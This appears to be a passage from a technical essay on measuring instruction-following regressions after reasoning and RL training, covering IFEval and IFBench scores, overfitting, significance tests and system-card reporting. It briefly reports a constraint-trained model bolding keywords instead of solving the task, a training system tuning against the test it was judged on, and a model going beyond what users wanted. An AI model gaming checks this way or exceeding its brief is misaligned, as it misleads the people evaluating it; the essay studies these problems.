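| Model and stage | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MATH500 | MATH500, thinking | HumanEval | HumanEval, thinking |
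|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, SFT | 80.2 | 20.0 | 43.2 | 61.2 | 85.3 | 51.4 |
| 8B, then RL | 85.8 | 20.6 | 47.0 | 66.2 | 86.0 | 38.0 |
| 8B, then DPO | 89.6 | 32.7 | 54.2 | 70.4 | 83.2 | 32.6 |
| 8B, then SDPO | 90.0 | 42.7 | 50.2 | 69.6 | 85.5 | 26.2 |
| 70B, SFT | 83.5 | 22.6 | 44.2 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 65.0 |
| 70B, then RL | 90.8 | 25.9 | 56.2 | 66.4 | 91.8 | 37.5 |
| 70B, then DPO | 89.8 | 59.4 | 63.2 | 74.0 | 88.6 | 59.7 |

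Constraint-following, open-ended answer quality and maths all improved from SFT to the final model at both sizes. The 8B model's last stage, SDPO, did involve a small trade-off like Qwen3's. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 10 points and lowered the MATH500 score by 4 with thinking off. With thinking on, the MATH500 score fell by less than a point.

In the 70B model, RL cut the average response length on three chat tests from 367 to 253 tokens, and preference training (DPO) raised it to 495. Some of the large AlpacaEval gain from DPO may therefore come from longer answers. The IFEval score fell by only one point, so the longer answers did little harm to constraint-following.

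Coding with thinking on is the exception. Over the later stages, the 8B model's HumanEval score fell from 51.4 to 26.2 with thinking on but hardly changed with thinking off. Its score on MBPP, another Python test, rose slightly with thinking on. The model could probably still program, and the HumanEval drop more likely came from how it presented its code after thinking. Its average over the 15 main tests in thinking mode rose from 50.0 to 55.1, which hides the drop.

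### How far the repair extends

As with Tülu 3, the IFEval gains probably overstate the general improvement, because Xu and colleagues took some of the constraints in their SFT and RL data from IFEval itself. The 70B model's IFEval score rose from 65.1 in the 2025 version to 87.8 in the 2026 version, but its score on IFBench, a different test of constraint-following, rose only from 20.7 to 25.7. Llama 3.3 70B had a similar IFEval score of 90.2 but scored 41.3 on IFBench. Training on familiar kinds of constraint seems to have improved performance much less on other kinds.

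Thinking did help with the unfamiliar constraints, raising the final IFBench score from 25.7 to 32.7 at 70B and from 35.3 to 44.3 at 8B. Xu and colleagues do not report IFEval by stage with thinking on, so it is unclear whether the later stages improved constraint-following as much with thinking on as with it off.

The repair can also be limited to one language. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares a model after SFT and after 40 further steps of RL. The English IFEval score rose from 66.4 to 82.8, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 72.9 to 74.4. On a Hindi version of IFEval, the score fell from 52.7 to 50.6. That drop is small enough to be chance, but Hindi showed none of the 16-point gain seen in English.

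### Different next steps from one checkpoint

Xu and colleagues also gave separate copies of the 8B model different further training after SFT, an experiment that provides more evidence about the remedy than the stage table does. Offline DPO used pairs of answers prepared in advance, while online DPO used answers the model wrote during training. A judge model scored the online answers on how well they served the request, and no program checked the constraints.

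| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RL with constraint checks | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RL, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

All the copies shared a starting point, so earlier training cannot explain the differences between them. Online DPO improved IFEval scores as much as RL did, although only RL rewarded the model directly for passing the checks. Offline DPO had no effect on the scores. These results fit Chen and colleagues' finding that fresh, self-generated data protects a model's other abilities, and they suggest that such data also helps it gain new ones. Combining RL with online DPO worked best, so a developer has reason to use both.

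### What the stage tables cannot separate

These tables cannot show how much harm CoT data did, because each stage changes several things at once. Between stages 2 and 3, Qwen3 moved from RL to SFT, from reasoning problems to a broad mixture, and from one kind of response to two, and it also trained for longer. Any of these changes could have caused the small loss in maths or the gain in constraint-following.

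The order of the stages also matters. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a sequence much like Qwen3's, with RL on reasoning and coding first, then RL on instruction-following, and training on human preferences last. If developers always put general training last, their final scores mostly reflect what that training can repair, and do not show how the model would have scored if it had needed no repair.

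Some tables of results by training stage include no instruction-following tests. The table in *EngGPT2* (2026) covers only two knowledge tests and AIME, so it could not show a loss in constraint-following. The AIME score rose from 47 to 53 after SFT and to 70 after the next stage.

A developer could isolate the effect of the reasoning data by repeating the whole training sequence with one change. For DeepSeek-R1, this would mean removing the thinking sections from the 600,000 reasoning examples, as Ren and colleagues did with theirs, and then running the same SFT and RL. The difference between the two final models would show what effect the long reasoning still has after general training. A third run, with the reasoning but without the general data, would show how much instruction-following the general data restored. The DeepSeek team put the cost of training R1 from the existing base model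 at about $82,000 (41,000 GPU hours), so a company that trains such models could afford the experiment.

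## How to measure and report a regression

A regression is a drop in a model's score from one version to the next. Whether one appears after training on chain-of-thought data depends on the comparison model, the checkpoint, the test, the scoring rule, the limit on output length and the number of runs.

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on long maths reasoning, and whether IFEval showed a gain or a loss depended on both the comparison model and the checkpoint. The choice of test also matters, since the same training improved AlpacaEval scores much more reliably than IFEval scores.

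The output limit matters because a response that reaches it usually fails. In *ArgGYM* (2026), which trains a model on structured argument problems, the original model hit a limit of 65,536 tokens in 9.9% of its answers and the trained model in 0.8%, so finishing more often could by itself account for several points of improvement. Training on long reasoning can instead make a model hit the limit more often. Unless researchers report the share of unfinished responses, readers can't tell whether a model failed to follow a word limit or never reached its answer.

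### One response, four scores

Zhou and colleagues defined four scores for IFEval. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that it meets. Each has a strict version, which checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, and a loose version, which allows small additions.

For the loose score, the program makes eight versions of the response. It uses every combination of three edits, including no edit at all: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line and deleting the last line. A constraint counts as met if any version meets it:

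$$\text{loose}(y, c) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8}\ \text{strict}(T_t(y), c)$$

Here *y* is the response, *c* is the constraint, *T* is one of the eight combinations of edits, and "strict" is 1 if the text meets the constraint and 0 if not.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants at most 20 words, no commas and the closing phrase "Any other questions?" The model writes three lines. The first is "Sure, here is a short explanation:" and the second is "Air scatters blue light more than red light so blue reaches us from every direction." The third is the closing phrase.

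| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 words | not met (24 words) | met (18 without the first line) |
| No commas | not met ("Sure,") | met without the first line |
| Closing phrase | met | met |
| **Instruction-level accuracy** | 33% | 100% |
| **Prompt-level accuracy** | 0% | 100% |

Loose scoring is useful when a model puts a required closing phrase in bold, which a simple text match would reject. But it can also pass a 24-word response when the user asked for 20 words. Zhou and colleagues warn about such false passes and use loose scores to supplement strict ones.

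The choice of scoring rule also makes a large difference on the full test. GPT-4 scored 76.9% by the harshest rule (strict, prompt-level) and 85.4% by the most lenient (loose, instruction-level). PaLM 2 S, a weaker Google model, scored 43.1% and 59.1%. The size of a regression also depends on the rule. A model that fell from GPT-4's scores to PaLM 2 S's would lose 34 points by the harshest rule and 26 by the most lenient.

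### Why scores from different papers disagree

Papers often report different metrics under the name "IFEval". Ren and colleagues used strict instruction-level accuracy, while Li and colleagues, who tested prompts that told models to reason, used the loose version. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, scores a response as zero if it is in the wrong language or excessively repetitive, even if it meets the constraints. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), the subscript "ins" can mislead readers because it marks prompt-level accuracy.

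Scores also depend on parts of the test setup other than the scoring rule. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a score of 63.6 under the most lenient rule, but the same model scored 74.7 in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). Since the lower score already used the most lenient rule, the 11-point gap must come from something else, such as the chat format, the software or the decoding method. A gap that large could hide or mimic most of the regressions reported in research on CoT data.

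The remedy is to retest the starting model in the same setup as the trained one, instead of copying its score from an earlier paper. *ArgGYM* did this, and also chose its checkpoint using a separate set of problems so that the final test did not influence the choice.

### Tests with unfamiliar constraints

IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint are public, and developers such as the Tülu 3 and Apertus 1.5 teams have written training data around them. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every few words in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

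Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they have learned its particular constraints more than the general skill. The team's training experiments are better evidence for this than the low IFBench scores, which could also reflect the deliberate choice of difficult constraints. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with RL on 29 further constraints plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. Including all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number of IFEval constraints had much less effect on the IFBench score.

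Models can even overfit to the numbers in a constraint. In another experiment, a model trained on prompts with limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. It did worse than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20, although the kind of constraint was the same. Training on a wider range that included 1 to 20 worked about as well as training on 1 to 20 alone, and often better.

A developer could therefore fix a regression on IFEval by training the model on its constraints, and still have a model that follows other constraints poorly. This training can also make open-ended answers worse. RL on constraints raised the Tülu model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. When given a prompt to find the most profitable price at a flower shop, in at least 972 words and with certain keywords, a model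 trained too heavily on constraints repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and did not solve the problem.

Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a reward for answers that people would like. With this reward, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to its original level. But it lost more than half of the gain from constraint training on IFEval, where it scored 86.1, and about three quarters of the gain on IFBench, where it scored 30.0.

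IFBench is open to the same kind of tuning. *LIFT* (2026) notes that IFBench's creators also published a training set that uses the checking programs as rewards. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes an automated system that monitors test results while it trains a model. The model's IFBench score rose from 52.9 to 59.9 as the system began to monitor IFBench and then another constraint test. A test used to guide training is no longer an independent check on that training.

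Among newer tests, *LIFT* includes constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of a response, whereas those in IFEval and IFBench apply to the whole response. M-IFEval covers French, Japanese and Spanish. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses requests that go against habits learned in training, so it is well suited to testing whether a model that has learned to explain everything can give only a number when asked.

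### How large a loss has to be

A test is a sample of the requests that its designers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger pool and asks how far the score might be from the score on the whole pool. For a pass rate *p* on *n* prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 65% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of 2.1 points. If two models both score near 65% and their scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.9 points. At the usual 95% threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the scores must differ by about 5.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

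The same calculation can be applied to two of the losses that Fu and colleagues found on MathIF, where each prompt combines a maths problem with constraints. After SFT on long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B obeyed every constraint on 33 of 420 prompts, down from 67. That drop of 8.1 percentage points has a standard error of 2.22 points, so it is about 3.6 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 42 prompts to 33, a drop of 2.1 points. This is 1.1 standard errors, so it could be chance.

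### Counting the prompts that switch

The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from different prompts. When both models answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt removes much of the noise, since a hard prompt is usually hard for both. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every prompt on which the models agree. If *b* prompts switch from pass to fail and *c* switch from fail to pass, the net loss in standard errors is

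$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

If the training did no net harm, each switch is equally likely to go either way. Suppose that 81 IFEval prompts switch, 46 for the worse and 35 for the better. The net loss is 11 prompts, or 2.0 points, and *z* is 11/9, or 1.2. Chance alone would give a result at least this bad about 13% of the time. If the two scores were treated as independent, the same loss would be only 0.7 standard errors. With 81 switches, a loss of about 3.3 points would reach the 95% threshold, compared with 5.7 points without pairing.

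On larger collections of tests, pairing can detect very small losses. When Kübler and colleagues stored some of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's internal values less precisely, its accuracy over several tests fell by 0.79 points. If there were no real loss, the chance of answers switching so unevenly between right and wrong would be about 1 in 60,000.

The published MathIF scores alone give a range for the result of a paired test. For the 7B model, if all 33 passes after training were on prompts it had also passed before, then 34 prompts switched, all from pass to fail, and *z* is 5.8. If none of the passes overlapped, 100 prompts switched in one direction or the other, and *z* is 3.4. The loss is clear in either case. For the 1.5B model, *z* could be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.0, so we would also need the number of prompts that switched to tell whether that loss was real.

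Senthil Kumar's comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off reports how many prompts switched between pass and fail. The largest loss was in the 1.7B model, where about 64 prompts switched to fail and 45 to pass. That difference is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the threshold. All five models got worse, which makes a real effect more likely, but they answered the same prompts, so their results aren't independent.

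### What the standard error leaves out

A model that picks its words at random may pass a prompt once and fail it the next time. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Always choosing the most likely token does not fully solve this. Kübler and colleagues note that the hardware and how requests are grouped can still change the output through rounding errors.

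Sampling several answers per prompt reduces this kind of noise. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two answers per prompt cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these two parts prediction noise and data noise, and notes that only prediction noise matters when comparing models on one fixed set of prompts.

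Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier scores. In his example with true-or-false questions, this left the total variance of a single answer unchanged but turned all of it into variance between questions, which repeated answers to the same questions cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature also means testing the model at a setting that users may not have.

Testing one trained model repeatedly does not show whether a second training run would give the same result. When Ren and colleagues repeated their training, IFEval scores varied more between runs at some earlier checkpoints than at the end. A team that trains once and tests midway could easily mistake this variation for an effect of its data.

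The simple formula also assumes that prompts are independent. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage was about three times the simple one. Instruction-level scores on IFEval have a similar problem, because one failed response can break three constraints. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small. Its method keeps related items together and compares a model with itself to check that the procedure doesn't find a false difference.

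A result that misses the threshold for statistical significance does not show that a model is unharmed. In the example with 81 switches, the loss is not significant, but the 95% range runs from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 5.3. To claim that training did no serious harm, a developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, say 3 points, and show that the whole range lies within that limit. This example would fail because its range includes losses of more than 3 points.

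### How an average hides a collapse

An average can hide a large loss on one test. If one test out of ten falls by 30 points and the other nine rise by 4 each, the average rises by 0.6. The constraint-trained Tülu model's average over IFEval, IFBench, AlpacaEval, GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard rose from 60.3 to 62.8, while its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. Composite measures such as the Transferability Index, which divides the change on other tasks by the gain in maths, can hide a loss in the same way.

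Reporting every test separately avoids this but makes false alarms more likely. If training changed nothing and a team ran 20 independent tests at the 95% confidence level, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Before training, the team should name the tests that matter most, and afterward it should confirm any surprising loss with fresh prompts.

### Passing once and passing every time

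Average accuracy can also hide a loss of consistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every prompt six times. If *c* of the *n* answers to a prompt are correct, the estimated chance that *k* answers would all be correct is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

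If a model gets one of six answers to a prompt wrong, its single-try accuracy on that prompt is 83%, but its pass⁴ is only 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass⁴ values for the four prompts in a family to estimate the chance of getting 16 answers right in a row. If a fine-tuned model goes from 24 correct answers out of 24 in every family to 23, its single-try accuracy falls by 4 points and its consistent accuracy falls by 67.

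The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the family measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the family measure. The family measure is noisier, with a margin of error of 7.6 points for Opus 5.5 compared with 2.6 on single tries, but the gap between the two models grew by more than the margin did.

More reasoning mostly improved consistency. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its chance of getting at least one answer right in a family stayed near 100%. The effect was large on maths and symbol tasks (55.1% to 97.5%) and small on images (66.8% to 69.9%). Two models tested at different effort levels can therefore appear to differ in ability when the gap comes mainly from the effort setting.

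These results do not show how CoT training changes consistency, because Kelly and colleagues compared finished models and chose prompts that some model had already failed. Only 52 of the prompts test constraints. But researchers could apply the same measure to IFEval before and after training, which would require several answers per prompt. They could also separate wrong answers from refusals and unfinished responses, as Kelly and colleagues do. Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% on the family measure, but would have scored 67.4% if its refusals had counted as correct.

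### What model reports disclose

Some developers now test the regressions they report for statistical significance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a table of the share of responses without disallowed content on difficult prompts. The table marks significant changes from GPT-5.3 Instant, using the exact McNemar test. These are four of its eight categories.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | Significant change from GPT-5.3 |
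|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 | yes |
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 | yes |
| Hate | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.827 | no |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 | no |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to its predecessor in every category where the change was not statistically significant. One of those categories was hate, where the score fell by 7.7 points, more than the statistically significant 5.1-point drop on sexual content. The table doesn't give the number of prompts or how many results switched between models, so readers cannot tell how large a loss the test could have missed. The score in the last row fell with each new model. Testing each model only against the one before it can miss a series of small losses that add up to a large one.

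OpenAI handles answer length well in the card. Longer answers tend to score higher on its health test, as they do on AlpacaEval, so OpenAI reported the raw score, the average length and a score adjusted for length. The gain over GPT-5.3 Instant was 3.0 points before the adjustment and 1.8 after.

In the summary of the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI disclosed a regression: the model went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI plotted scores against levels of reasoning effort in a preview of the same models, instead of reporting a single number. In an August update, OpenAI warned against comparing the update's results directly with those in older cards, because the graders and datasets change.

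OpenAI was less careful with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement gave the highest score at any effort level for each test. Taking the maximum tends to pick lucky runs. If five effort levels were equally good and each score had an independent error of 2 points, the best of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Taking the maximum can also hide a regression at the effort level that most users choose. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card did not always explain properly how OpenAI ran the tests.

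Other reports leave out the tests that could reveal a loss. The stage-by-stage table in *EngGPT2* has no test of instruction-following, although the report calls its three tests "representative". *InfiX-V1* (2026) includes IFBench among its general tests but omits IFEval. That is a reasonable choice for a new model, but it prevents comparison with older models that have only IFEval scores.

### A minimal reporting table

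A short table can give readers most of what they need to judge a claimed regression. This one describes how long maths reasoning affected Qwen3-14B's IFEval score in the experiment by Ren and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-14B-Base, 64.2 |
| Trained model | 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning, 68.9 |
| Alternative | same problems and solutions without the reasoning, 71.7 |
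| Change against the start | +4.7 |
| Change against the alternative | −2.8 |
| Checkpoint | last, after eight passes |
| Lowest score during training | 35.6, after a quarter of a pass (average of three runs) |
| Scoring rule | strict, instruction-level, thinking section removed |
| Answers per prompt | one |
| Output limit | 32,768 tokens |
| Unfinished responses | not given in the main results |
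| Training runs | three with reasoning, one without |
| Constraints that switched, each way | not given in the main results |
| Worst change on another test | full compliance with harmful requests, 20.0% to 53.7% |

The two missing entries are easy to add because the marking program already has the information. Counting the results that switched would show whether the 2.8-point loss is larger than chance would produce on these prompts, and counting the unfinished responses would show how much of the loss came from them.
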